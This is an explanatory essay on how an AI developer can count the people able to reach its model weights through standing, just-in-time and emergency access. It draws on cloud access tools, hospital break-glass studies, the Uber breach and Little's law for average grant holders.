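The *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* described people who were eligible for access to classified information but didn't have it. Some had been approved but hadn't yet needed the information, and others no longer needed it for their work but still held sensitive positions. An AI developer's eligible list probably includes both kinds of people, such as a new engineer who hasn't had her first on-call shift and a researcher whose project ended in the spring.

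The comparison is limited because a person becomes eligible for a clearance only after a background investigation, whereas an engineer may become eligible for a grant by joining the right team. The clearance figures may also be unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete. These included statistics on how many people held clearances and how long the process took. Splitting a headcount into two groups makes it more informative only if the developer can count both correctly.

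### Who is eligible

The larger number depends on who could get a grant. Anthropic's phrase "can request" is too loose a test, because all 1,500 employees of the hypothetical developer can open the request form.

It is better to count a person if an approver could grant at least one plausible access request from them under the current policy, with no change to their job.

Suppose the invented developer's policy limits grants to engineers on certain teams, who must have current security training and a work-related reason. The test would settle these cases as follows:

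- A recruiter fills in the form. The policy doesn't allow anyone to approve her request, so she isn't eligible.
- An engineer on one of the teams has never asked for access. She is eligible, because she could ask tomorrow.
- An approver rejected an engineer's last two requests because the reasons were weak. He is still eligible, because a better reason could succeed.
- An engineer's training certificate expired last week, but she can renew it online in an afternoon. She should count as eligible, since the obstacle would hardly delay a patient insider.
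- A researcher will join one of the teams next month. He isn't eligible yet and should enter the count when he moves.

A developer is most likely to dispute the case of the rejected engineer. It might say that its approvers are strict and would let in only 20 of the 120 engineers. That could be true, but nobody outside the company can check a prediction about what an approver would do, and a new approver may be less strict. The developer can report its rejection rate separately as evidence that approval is a real obstacle. If it wants a smaller headcount, it can take the other 100 engineers off the eligible list.

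Some policies don't name any teams and leave the decision to the approver's judgment. Anyone who could give an acceptable reason in their current job would then be eligible, which might include most of the technical staff. The count would be large and somewhat uncertain because the policy itself leaves open how many people could get access.

The test considers only the present policy because any company could change its rules next year and give everybody access. Without this restriction, all employees would always be eligible. The developer separately reports the policy administrators, the people who could make such a change today.

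The written policy may also differ from the settings of the access system. If the policy names certain teams but the software lets an approver approve anyone, a careless or deceived approver could give the recruiter access to the weights. The developer should count everyone the software would let in, because the written rule wouldn't stop them. In Entra, for example, a company can make a whole group eligible for a role, and Microsoft explains that anyone who joins the group becomes eligible too. An engineer could therefore become eligible because somebody added her to a group for another reason, and the written policy wouldn't show it.

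## Finding everyone whose request would be approved

A count of eligible people has to start with the access system's settings, because they determine whose requests are approved. Following one request from start to finish makes the settings easier to understand.

### How a request becomes access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes a tool called TEAM that companies can install to give engineers temporary access to cloud accounts. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in one of those accounts and an engineer needs to repair a damaged copy. Under the procedure in AWS's *Solution workflow*, she would get access like this:

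1. Long before the fault, an administrator wrote an eligibility policy that covers her team.
2. She opens a request form, which offers only the accounts and permissions she is eligible for.
3. She picks one and enters a start time, a duration and a business justification.
4. TEAM notifies the approvers for that account. One of them approves or rejects the request, and nobody can approve their own.
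5. At the start time, TEAM links her identity to the approved permissions, and she can open sessions in the account.
6. When the time is up, TEAM deletes the link. If she needs longer, she has to submit a new request.

The eligibility policy matters most for a headcount. According to AWS's *TEAM Policies*, it specifies a person or group, the accounts they can request access to, the permissions they can have there, the maximum duration they can request and whether they need approval. One policy that specifies a group can make 60 engineers eligible at once.

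At Microsoft, engineers who support the company's online services must apply to become eligible to request privileged access. An engineer first needs a special account, which requires background screening, training and a manager's approval. She then asks to join a role that matches her work, which a manager must also approve. Joining puts her in a security group that, according to Microsoft, lets her request privileged access but doesn't grant it. She loses her eligibility automatically if she misses the yearly training or the screening required every two years.

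When she requests access, Microsoft's Lockbox system checks the request against her eligibility and rejects anything outside her scope before an approver sees it.

Some systems check the justification for a request more strictly than others. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, recommends that engineers cite a bug, ticket or customer case instead of writing free text, so that software can check whether they opened the data the case was about. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google (2024) requires them to cite an ongoing production emergency. Engineers who can get in only during an emergency are still eligible, because they can wait for one.

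AWS warns that a session opened just before a grant expires can stay open afterwards, for up to an hour at the default setting. A list of the grants in force at noon can therefore leave out someone who is still reading files.

### What companies have reported about removing permanent access

Google calls its version of just-in-time access "access on demand". It replaces permanent membership of a production role (an identity that runs software on Google's live systems) with eligibility for temporary membership. A colleague has to approve each grant, which typically lasts less than a day. For its most critical services, Google doesn't let anyone in alone even in an emergency, except to recover from a lockout. A security team audits every grant to those services.

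Google also tries to make grants unnecessary. Most engineers work through "safe proxies", tools that run only a fixed set of commands for them and require a colleague's approval for the risky ones. An engineer who can restart a server through a proxy but can't read its files doesn't belong in a count of people who could copy weights.

Google engineers Beekley and Bird (2022) report in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* that nobody on their team had "ambient unilateral access to production", meaning access that a person always has and can use alone. Everyone had to use an approved route or, as a last resort, the audited emergency process. This count of zero covers only standing privileges and doesn't include people who could use the other routes.

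Beekley and Bird also said that manual access to production had halved from the year before, after the team began to enforce its policy. They used "manual access" to mean commands that an engineer ran after a colleague approved the request. This figure measures activity, so it could have halved because the same engineers made half as many requests.

The clearest before-and-after figures for people come from Segment, a company that handles customer data for other businesses. Li writes in *Access Service* that Segment's engineers used to keep each access right until they left the company. Segment compared the privileged roles its employees held with those they had used in the previous 30 days, and found 60 percent of the access was unused. It then built a system in which engineers request a role for a limited time and a colleague approves the request.

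Afterwards, nobody had long-lived access to Segment's privileged cloud roles, and 90 percent fewer people had privileged access. More people had used an administrator role during the last 30 days than held one at the end of that period, because many grants had expired.

The number of people who held access fell by 90 percent, but Li doesn't report how many engineers could still request the same roles. If every former holder could, the number of people able to get in with a colleague's approval didn't fall. Segment did become safer against a thief with a stolen laptop, because far fewer accounts had access at any moment.

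Microsoft's IT organization made a similar change. It removed administrators' permanent rights and let them take on a role temporarily, normally for four to eight hours. Every quarter, the employee, their manager and the role's owner must all confirm that the employee still needs the role. Microsoft doesn't say how many permanent rights there were before and after the change, but it mentions that one support team serves more than 40,000 administrators. That figure covers the whole company, so it can't be used as the number eligible for any one system. It does show how many administrators a company can have while it works to remove all persistent access.

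Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) describes a significant reduction in elevated roles with access to engineering systems. The number of roles doesn't show how many people have access, because one role can have a hundred members and one person can have ten roles.

### Building the list

The count has to start with the weights and then identify the people who could get access to them. Going through the staff list and asking each team who has access would probably miss some eligible people who have forgotten they have it.

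1. List every place that holds a usable copy of the weights, including training checkpoints, backups and the servers that run the model for customers.
2. For each place, list the roles that can read the files. Include software accounts, and roles that can change the permissions on the storage.
3. For each role, list everyone who holds it permanently and everyone who is eligible for it.
4. Replace each group with its members, and each group inside it with its members, until no groups are left.
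5. Replace each software account with the people who can act as that account.
6. Remove anyone whose request the system would always refuse.
7. Match the remaining accounts to employees and remove duplicates.

People often reach weights through software accounts. At Google, members of a production role can read the data the role owns and run code with its authority. If the only account that can read the weights belongs to the system that answers customers' prompts, the storage settings will show one reader and no people. The people to count are the members of that account's role and anyone eligible to become one.

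An engineer can also reach the weights by changing the software that reads them. Google treats code changes as the other main way into its production services, and for most of those services it requires colleagues to review code before it runs. If a developer lets an engineer deploy unreviewed code to a system that reads the weights, that engineer has standing access in practice and belongs in the count, even if the access system has no record of it. Where review is compulsory, almost everyone who works on the code could still propose a harmful change, so it is better to describe the review alongside the headcount than to count them all.

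Privileged Identity Management, the Microsoft Entra tool for temporary access, distinguishes "active" role assignments, which work at once, from "eligible" ones. Microsoft tells customers that permanent and eligible assignments give the same access, but that some people don't need it all the time. A list of the people in each role would leave out nearly everyone who is eligible if it included only active assignments.

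Counting everyone in the active list would also mix people who have temporarily activated a role with people who hold permanent rights. When an engineer activates a role, Privileged Identity Management adds a temporary active assignment for her within seconds, according to Microsoft's *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. Whoever is counting has to check whether each active assignment came from an activation and when it ends.

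A counter who expands a group into its present members can still miss people. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* shows that a person in Entra can be eligible for membership or ownership of a group. If the group has a role that can read the weights, an eligible person who isn't a member today can get that role by activating her membership. The counter should therefore list both the present members of each group and the people who can activate membership. People who can activate ownership count as policy administrators, like the group's present owners.

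The developer with 1,500 employees from the previous examples has three roles that can read its weights. After expanding the groups, it finds:

| Role that can read the weights | Standing holders | Eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models for customers | 0 | 70 |
| Doing research on the models | 0 | 59 |
| Administering the storage | 4 | 9 |

Before the expansion, the research role's eligible list had one entry, a group. The group had 41 members, and another 18 people could activate membership.

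The table adds up to 142 but covers only 124 people, because it counts 18 of them twice. Thirteen engineers are eligible for both the customer and research roles, four others are eligible for both the customer and storage roles, and one standing holder is also eligible for the research role. Counting each person once gives 4 standing holders and 120 other eligible engineers. Two more people can get in only through break-glass access, which brings the total to the 126 reported earlier.

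Even after duplicate account names are removed, a list can count the same person more than once. Microsoft's IT organization gives administrators separate identities for different services, so one engineer can appear three times under three names. Matching entries by employee number usually solves this. Shared accounts cause an undercount, because one entry may stand for everybody who knows the password or can take it out of a password vault.

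Some people on the list may not be eligible. TEAM doesn't accept requests for an account that requires approval but has an empty approver group. Eligibility in Entra can have a start and an end date. Someone whose eligibility has ended can request a renewal, but only an administrator can approve it, so they aren't counted until one does.

### People and routes that a simple count misses

#### Automatic approval

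Some systems approve requests by rule, without a person reviewing them. In TEAM, each eligibility policy specifies whether approval is required, but there is also a global switch. AWS's *Administrator Guide* explains that turning this switch off lets every eligible person in without approval, whatever their policies require. An assessor who checks only the 120 engineers' policies could see approval required in every one and miss that the global switch has turned it off.

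The counter should check both the global settings and each policy, then compare them with the request log. Automatic approvals usually appear there as decisions made within a second or two, with either no approver or a software account listed. Anyone who can get in this way belongs in the smaller count of people who don't need anyone's approval.

Under a stricter rule, a system might approve a request automatically only if the engineer is on call and an alarm is active. She can still get in without a colleague's decision at those times, so the smaller number should include her, with a note about the condition.

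#### On-call rotations

Barrett and colleagues describe temporary access that follows a schedule, for example through on-call shifts or group memberships that expire. The engineer on call may get access without requesting it, and the next week it passes to someone else.

At the invented developer, 18 of the 70 people eligible for the customer role take turns on call, two each week, and have no other route to the weights. The access system shows only two of them on any given day, so a count based on that day's settings would give 104 eligible engineers instead of 120.

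All 18 belong in the count, because each will become eligible without a change of job or policy. The group's history shows the rotation as names added and removed at the same hour every week. The on-call schedule is a better source, since it also includes a new engineer whose first shift is next month. If being on shift gives access without approval, the whole rotation should go into the smaller number too.

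#### Approvers who are also eligible

A developer can use the same group for eligibility and approval, so that teammates approve each other. AWS considers this valid, and it adds nobody to the headcount.

Approvers can still be hard to find when someone checks the overlap. In Entra, the approver list is attached to the role's policy, not its member list, according to the security company SpecterOps. In AWS's separate approval service, approvers aren't users or roles in the main permission system, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works with IAM*. An export of users and roles would omit these approvers.

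The counter should compare the approver list with the eligible list, then look for pairs in the log who regularly approve each other's requests. This pattern may be innocent in a team of three, but it means that two people who agreed to steal the weights could do so without anyone else's help, and so could an attacker who took over both accounts.

#### Policy administrators

The people who can change the eligible list may be in a different part of the system from the list, so someone who counts only the administrators with the obvious title may count the wrong people. In Entra, Privileged Role Administrators and Global Administrators manage assignments to directory roles. But if the weights are in Microsoft's Azure storage, its owners, its User Access Administrators and the administrators of the subscription that contains it manage access. A Privileged Role Administrator can't see those assignments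 by default.

A developer that builds its own tool on top of a cloud service has administrators at both levels. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager running alongside Entra and Azure, so people who can change permissions directly in Azure may matter as much as those who run AccessManager. TEAM can't grant access to the most powerful AWS account, which manages the company's whole AWS organization, so TEAM's records won't show requests for it from the people who use it.

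Administrator roles can also have eligible members, who can activate the role on request. They should be counted with the policy administrators, just as an engineer who can activate a reading role counts as eligible. At Microsoft, the managers who approve an engineer's entry into a Lockbox role also influence who is eligible. They count if their approval alone is enough once the engineer has passed the other checks.

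#### People who can reset a login

A help-desk worker may have no access to the weights and no rights in the access system. But if she can replace an engineer's password and security key, she can log in as that engineer and use the engineer's standing privilege or submit a request in the engineer's name. Microsoft advises customers to restrict privileged accounts in identity and management systems for a similar reason. An attacker who takes over those systems can use them to attack important systems.

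People who can reset an eligible person's login credentials appear in the login system's list of administrators but not in the weight store's records. The count should include those who can replace everything the eligible person needs to log in. If login requires both a password and a security key, someone who can reset only the password can't log in as that person on her own.

They don't change policy, so they aren't policy administrators, and the developer should report them as a separate group. If the group is large, preventing the ordinary help desk from resetting these 126 people's logins would be better than arguing about whether to count it. If the logs show a reset followed within hours by an access request from the same account, the developer should look into it.

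#### Grants without a gap

Segment offered a version of temporary access whose expiry date moved later each time an engineer used it, so someone who used it every week would never lose it. The company didn't offer this for its more sensitive roles, which required periodic approval.

Renewed grants appear in the log as several short periods for one person and role, each starting before or just as the previous one ends. The counter should join them into one period before deciding what access the person held. An engineer with thirteen back-to-back weekly grants had access for practically the whole quarter. A single grant can also last that long, since TEAM allows grants of up to 8,000 hours, or about eleven months.

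Such people are already in the larger number. Moving them to the smaller one needs more thought, because a colleague may have seriously examined each renewal. It is safer to report them as having continuous access and to say how often someone must approve it.

#### AI agents

Microsoft has begun to let AI agents receive and activate eligible roles in Azure, as a preview feature. An engineer who can instruct an agent to activate a role and copy files can reach the weights through it, so the count should include her but not the agent. The eligible list will show the agent's identity, and whoever is counting has to find out who can give it instructions, as with any other software account.

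### The breach at Uber

In September 2022 an attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber through a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker then accessed several employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions to a number of internal tools. Uber said it had not seen the attacker access the production systems that run its apps or the databases that store sensitive user information.

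Uber's statement doesn't mention its privileged access management system, the software that controls access to other systems. In SC Media's *Uber confirms hack in the latest access and identity nightmare*, security researcher Corben Leo says the hacker described finding credentials on Uber's internal network that gave administrator access to this system. Sophos' *Uber has been hacked, boasts hacker* compares such a credential to a password that unlocks many other passwords, but says it was unclear how far the intruder had got with it.

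If the hacker's account is right, it didn't matter much which Uber employees were eligible for which systems. Someone with administrator rights over the access system may be able to make any account eligible, or take a stored credential and skip the request. A headcount that lists 126 engineers but not the people who run the access system would omit some of the most useful targets in the company.

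The case also suggests counting everyone who can get the administrators' credentials. The invented developer has six policy administrators. If they kept a working administrator password in a folder that 300 employees could open, at least 300 people could change the policy, though the access system would still list six. To find everyone with this access, the developer has to search its scripts, shared folders and password vaults for administrator credentials and list who can read them in each place.

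The access system also has its own software account, which it uses to add people to roles and remove them. Anyone who can act as that account can grant access without a request. Such a grant appears in the weight store's records as a role assignment with no matching request in the access system.

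## Counting people who hold emergency access

A developer that gives nobody permanent access to its weights depends on its approval system, which can fail. Microsoft describes one way a company can lock itself out of Entra. The company makes all its top administrator roles temporary and requires approval to activate them, but then every approver it named leaves. If it named no approvers, the approvers default to whichever top administrators have an active role at that moment. If there are none, nobody can approve a request, and the company can no longer administer its own accounts.

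This failure can happen only at companies that have removed all permanent administrator access. Microsoft also lists more ordinary failures: the service that checks employees' logins may be down, a phone network outage may keep administrators from getting their login codes, or the last person with full administrator rights may have left the company.

Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, health care organizations must have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, according to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*. They must also give each user a unique identity and be able to record and examine what happens in their systems. The section sets no limit on how many people may use the emergency procedure.

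### How companies set up emergency access

Microsoft advises companies to create at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role, which has very broad powers in Entra. It recommends that the role be permanently active rather than eligible for activation, that the credentials never expire, and that the accounts be exempt from any login rule that could block them in a crisis. The accounts shouldn't belong to any individual, and their credentials should be kept in fireproof safes in separate places, where several administrators can get them.

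This arrangement can lead to an undercount, because a list of employees with permanent roles may be empty even though two shared accounts have permanent roles and several employees can use each one. Microsoft also allows each administrator to have a separate emergency account instead, which makes it easier to count the people with access and to see who used an account.

An emergency account may belong to an application rather than a person. *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account* (2025) describes a backup route of this kind, in which the application's identity also has the Global Administrator role. Its private key never leaves a small hardware device. A search of staff accounts would miss this route, so the people to count are those who can get hold of the device.

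Google's break-glass mechanism bypasses the authorization system completely. Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting it to the engineers responsible for keeping services running. One version, for when Google's usual checks on users and devices fail, should work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. The count for that version should include only engineers who are allowed to use it and can get into a panic room.

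A third design is self-approval with an alarm. A user who lacks permission sees a warning, enters a reason for overriding it and gets access immediately, while the system notifies a manager or the security team. Many hospitals use this design. Because it has no separate credential to keep in a safe, the count includes everyone the system allows to override the warning.

### Why emergency holders resemble standing holders

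An emergency account usually has its access rights all the time, and using it doesn't require anyone's approval. The count of people who can get in without approval therefore includes the invented developer's 5 emergency holders.

How closely emergency access resembles standing access depends on the attacker. A credential kept offline, such as in a safe, is much better protected against a remote attacker than standing access is, because malware on an engineer's laptop can't reach it. Self-approval doesn't add this protection, because an attacker who controls the engineer's account can also approve the request.

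The safe does little to stop an insider who is allowed to open it, and the alarm helps only if someone reacts before she finishes copying the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them takes almost four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but only 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A security team that cuts the connection half an hour after the alarm would stop the slower theft but would be too late to stop the faster one.

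The review may not establish what she did, either. Barrett and colleagues warn that a record of someone opening a free-form session doesn't show what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of a review changes behavior. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records in Norway, cites two surveys. In one, 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record that they had read it. In the other, 14.7 percent agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. These respondents had a legitimate reason to look and presumably wanted to keep their jobs. An employee who plans to sell the weights and leave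 the country has less reason to care about a review.

A developer could object that counting emergency holders the same as standing holders gives it no credit for its safe, alarm and reviews. It might even abolish the emergency route to lower its count, and later be locked out. Also reporting how many people have only emergency access mostly solves this. "Six people can get in without approval, two of them only through the emergency route" gives readers the total and lets them judge how much protection the alarm adds.

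Some emergency accounts can manage roles but can't open the weights directly, and the people who can use them count as policy administrators. People who can use an emergency account that also reads the weights belong in the smaller number.

### When a split credential changes the count

When an emergency credential is split, no single person can use it. One safe might contain a hardware key and another the PIN that unlocks it, with different people able to open each. These people need a colleague's cooperation, like an engineer who has to wait for an approver, so they belong in the larger number but not the smaller one. At the invented developer, two of the emergency holders have no other way in, so splitting the credential would reduce the number who can get in without approval from 6 to 4 and leave the larger number at 126.

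Splitting emergency access between a key and a PIN appears worthwhile under Nevo's formula. If all five emergency holders can get in alone, and each has a 98 percent chance of never leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If three of them can reach only the key and the other two only the PIN, a theft needs at least one dishonest person in each group, which has a chance of (1 − 0.98³)(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.2 percent.

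That calculation optimistically assumes that people turn dishonest independently. A dishonest engineer can recruit a friend or invent an emergency. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or someone standing over their desk. They also suggest that a second person's approval can serve as the emergency route for very unusual tasks. That keeps two people involved without safes, but it wouldn't help if the approval system itself failed.

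A split credential shouldn't change the count in these cases:

- One person can get both parts, such as a building manager with a master key to both safes.
- An administrator can replace the credential with a new one that she controls.
- Someone has seen both parts during an emergency or a drill, and the company hasn't changed them since.
- The parts are two halves of a short password, so someone with one half could guess the other.

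### How hospital emergency access became routine

The best evidence on how people use emergency access comes from hospitals, because many hospital record systems let staff override the normal limits and log each time they do. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large, and the reasons staff gave were too uninformative, for a useful audit.

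Hystad reports figures from Rostad's later doctoral thesis, which covered eight hospitals in Central Norway over one month. Staff used a general override 54,096 times, or 17 percent of the times anyone opened a record. They used a separate emergency override 67 times. Hystad's percentages for the two overrides imply different totals, but by the counts, staff used the general override about 800 times as often.

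The general override was for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't foreseen, such as treating a patient who had moved between departments. The emergency override was meant only for a crisis, and record systems typically make it more cumbersome to use, for instance by requiring a written reason and the user's password again. Someone who asked these hospitals only about "emergency access" would have found 67 uses, missed the general override, and seen no problem. A count has to include every route that lets people in without approval, whatever the organization calls it.

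*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a 2021 review, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users had used these overrides to authorize themselves to open records. They had done so for about half of 100,000 patients.

Habit seems to be part of the explanation. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, users opened about 15 percent of the documents they viewed through an override. Hystad cites a project there in which a third of the most frequent users didn't consciously choose the reason they gave. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the override irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

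Far more people can have access than an official list shows, as a later study in Portugal found. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *From Legislation to Practice*, followed a new break-glass system for genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto for 15 weeks in 2009. The hospital had authorized 11 doctors to read the reports. Anyone else who tried to open one was warned that they weren't authorized, but could continue by giving a reason. Each week the system emailed a summary to their superior.

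People outside the authorized group tried to open a genetic report 385 times. They gave up in 46 percent of cases, and 83 different people went ahead in the other 208. The choice was offered to 130 people outside the group, so with the 11 on the official list, at least 141 people could open a report.

Farinha and colleagues conclude that the warning reduced unauthorized access relative to the number of stored reports, but that number had tripled in a year. By their percentages, people outside the group had opened reports roughly 186 times in the same weeks of 2008, before the warning existed, so the absolute number of these openings didn't fall. The system was also new, and some users may have mistaken the warning for a software error and tried several times. Even so, the warning made many people stop, which a silent log wouldn't have done.

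In Australia's national My Health Record system, patients can restrict who sees their records, and clinics and pharmacies can override the restriction in an emergency. nexus-decode's *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) reports that national auditors found 205 emergency uses in March 2019, or 0.1 percent of record accesses, which is far below the Norwegian rate. But only 8.2 percent of the emergency uses were on records with any restriction to override.

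*Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a report by Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed clinics and pharmacies whose records showed emergency access during 2022. Of those that responded, 65 percent said there had been none, and only one in six gave the correct number. A developer could get equally poor answers by asking its team leaders how often people use emergency access.

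### What carries over to model weights

Hospitals have good reasons to be generous with overrides, since a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may kill the patient. In the thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad writes that in a crisis the availability of information "takes precedence over privacy concerns." Hystad describes the rule in health care as "when in doubt, allow", while most other safety-critical systems follow the opposite rule.

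An AI developer can usually refuse emergency access to model weights without serious harm. An outage cuts customers off for a few hours, and engineers can often fix it by restarting servers or switching to another copy, without reading the weights. The developer's emergency route should therefore be open to only a handful of people and might go unused for months, so a hospital's rate of 17 percent does not predict the rate for a weight store.

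The consequences of misuse differ too. A nurse who looks up a neighbor's record harms one person, and the hospital can at least use a later review to discipline the nurse and deter others. A stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, so an alarm reviewed a week later is less useful for weights than for patient records.

Overrides became routine in the hospitals because the access rules didn't fit the way people worked, so staff used the exception to do their ordinary jobs. That reason does apply to model weights. Engineers would probably do the same if approvals took two hours and the emergency route took two minutes.

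A fall in overrides isn't always an improvement, because it can result from broader normal access. Hystad describes a Norwegian hospital trust that gave staff broader normal access than it had planned, partly because they complained that the constant overrides were cumbersome. At an AI developer, a similar change would reduce emergency use but increase the number of standing holders or eligible people.

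### How to count emergency holders

The official list of emergency holders is a starting point, but the count should cover everyone who could use the route today.

1. Find every emergency route, including software identities and any override under another name. Microsoft advises companies to put emergency accounts in a group that is exempt from login restrictions, so the list of exemptions is a good place to look.
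2. List everyone who knows the credential, including anyone who has seen it since the company last changed it.
3. List everyone who could fetch it. This includes people who know the combination of the safe, hold a spare key or administer the password vault.
4. Remove anyone who lacks something else the route requires, such as a PIN or entry to a particular room.
5. Find out when someone last used the route, tested it and changed the credential. Check these dates against the dates on which people changed teams or left.
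6. Match the names to the lists of standing holders and policy administrators, so that nobody is counted twice.

Suppose a developer has four engineers on its official list. The emergency password is on a sheet of paper in a safe, and two office security managers also know the combination. Six engineers saw the password during a drill in March. One of them has since moved to another team and another has left the company. The developer then changed the combination but kept the same password, and the account accepts logins from anywhere.

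| Who could use the emergency account | People |
|---|---|
| Engineers on the official list | 4 |
| Security managers who can open the safe | 2 |
| Engineer who moved to another team | 1 |
| Engineer who left the company | 1 |
| Total | 8 |

Changing the password would cut the number from 8 to 6, and giving a new combination only to the four engineers would cut it to 4. If the safe had contained a hardware key that nobody can copy, the two former holders couldn't have kept the credential, and the count would have been 6 from the start.

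The engineer who left should appear in the count until the password changes. Closing her own account wouldn't end her emergency access, because the emergency account is separate. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* advises changing the credentials every 90 days, or immediately after staff changes. Microsoft also tells companies to change the safe's combination when someone with access leaves.

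A company that never tests its emergency accounts may discover in a crisis that the credential has expired or that the alarm doesn't work. If the alarm doesn't work, the people with emergency access in fact have standing access. Microsoft recommends testing the accounts and reviewing the list of authorized people at least every 90 days. Each test also exposes the credential to more people, unless it is stored on a device or the company changes it afterwards.

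### Signs of trouble

Frequent use is the easiest sign to spot. Norway's security code for the health sector treats every use of true emergency access as an irregularity requiring follow-up. A weight store could adopt the same rule, since it should have few enough cases to examine each one. If the alarm sounds every other day, its recipients will start to assume that nothing is wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, reviews can become a formality and break-glass use can become routine.

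The reasons people give for using emergency access are worth reading. In Porto, 18 percent of those who used break-glass access said they should have belonged to the authorized group. If an engineer keeps giving that reason, the developer should either make her eligible for normal access or find out why she keeps using the emergency route. It should also check whether the normal route was working at the time, because an emergency login on a day when approvers were answering within minutes needs a good explanation.

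Missing reviews are more serious, because the review is much of what distinguishes an emergency holder from a standing holder. According to GovTech Review's *My Health Record expansion "largely effective"*, the Australian auditors found that the operator of My Health Record didn't have sufficient checks on emergency access. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, found that a large hospital couldn't realistically audit all its overrides, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. A developer with three emergency logins a year has few enough to review them all.

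Microsoft advises companies to establish whether each use of emergency access was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then to check what the person did. Google often leaves this review to the engineer's own team, which might go through the past week's cases at a regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening something they don't need. At a weight store, though, the whole team may hold emergency access, so someone outside the team should also be alerted to each use and see the review.

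Shared accounts make every other check harder. If five people share an account, the log shows when the account opened the weights but not which of them used it. A sign-out sheet at the safe that holds the credential, or a camera in the room, can help identify the user, unless the credential is a password that people remember. If the developer can't name the person behind each past use, it should give each holder a separate emergency account and change the shared credential.

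## How approval time, grant length and logging change the meaning

At the invented developer from the earlier examples, 126 people could access the weights: 4 with standing access, 120 other eligible engineers and 2 who can use only the emergency route. That number would be the same whether grants lasted an hour or a month, whether approvers took two seconds or two days, and whether or not anyone kept a log. But all three affect how easily one of the 126, or a thief using one of their accounts, could get a copy of the weights out of the company.

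### The average number of people with access

Suppose the developer approves 30 requests a day, each for eight hours and each from a different engineer. A simple formula gives the average number of engineers who hold a grant at any moment:

average holders = grants per hour × average grant length in hours

Thirty grants a day is 1.25 an hour, and 1.25 × 8 = 10.

This is Little's law, a result about queues that John Little first proved in 1961. It applies to anything that arrives, stays for a while and leaves, such as shoppers in a supermarket or bottles in a wine cellar.

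*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that also works for grants. Suppose 15 of the engineers get access at 8 a.m. and the other 15 at noon. Then 15 people hold a grant until noon, 30 until 4 p.m., 15 until 8 p.m. and nobody overnight. That adds up to 60 + 120 + 60 = 240 person-hours, where a person-hour is one person holding access for one hour. Dividing 240 by the 24 hours in the day gives an average of 10 holders, and dividing it by the 30 grants gives an average length of 8 hours. Because both averages come from the same total, the average number of holders always equals the number of grants per hour times their average length in hours.

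The law is therefore exact for any past period, however unevenly the requests arrive, but it gives the average and not the peak. In this example, 30 engineers hold a grant in the early afternoon, three times the average of 10. Including the 4 standing holders, 14 people have access on average, 34 at the busiest time and 4 at night.

The formula is easy to misapply to an access log:

- It gives the average number of grants in force. This equals the number of people only if nobody holds two grants at once.
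- The length has to be the time people really had access. If every engineer's last session outlived her grant by an hour, the average would be 11.25 instead of 10.
- The average depends on the period. If engineers make the 30 requests only on weekdays, the average over a whole week is about 7.
- Grants that began before the period still count. If 45 engineers renew a seven-day grant every Monday, Tuesday's log contains no requests, but 45 people hold a grant all day.

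Little handles the last case by treating anything already in the system at the start as an arrival and counting only the time within the period. Each of the 45 engineers then contributes 24 hours on Tuesday, so the average is 45, as it should be.

### Access in person-hours

Person-hours make it easy to compare two access policies. The 30 grants come to 240 person-hours a day and the 4 standing holders add 96, for a total of 336. If all 124 people had standing access, the total would be 2,976, so temporary grants have cut it by about 89 percent.

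The table compares four policies. It leaves out the two people who have only emergency access.

| Policy | Average holders | Person-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 124 have standing access | 124 | 2,976 |
| 4 have standing access and 45 renew seven-day grants without a gap | 49 | 1,176 |
| 4 have standing access and 30 others get an eight-hour grant each day | 14 | 336 |
| 4 have standing access and 30 others get a two-hour grant each day | 6.5 | 156 |

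The same 124 people can get access to the weights under all of these policies. If a developer announced an 89 percent cut in access, the claim would be true of person-hours, but many readers would think 89 percent of the people had lost access.

How much the 89 percent cut in usable accounts helps depends on the attacker. The figure is about right for someone who steals a laptop at a random hour, because on average 14 accounts would work instead of 124. In the early afternoon, 34 would work. The cut does little against malware that can wait for a grant or a bribed engineer who can choose her own day.

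Person-hours also don't show how many people share the access. A company where 14 people have standing access and nobody else is eligible would have the same 336 person-hours a day. An intelligence service looking for a recruit would have 14 candidates at that company and 124 at this one. Person-hours should therefore accompany the headcount, not replace it.

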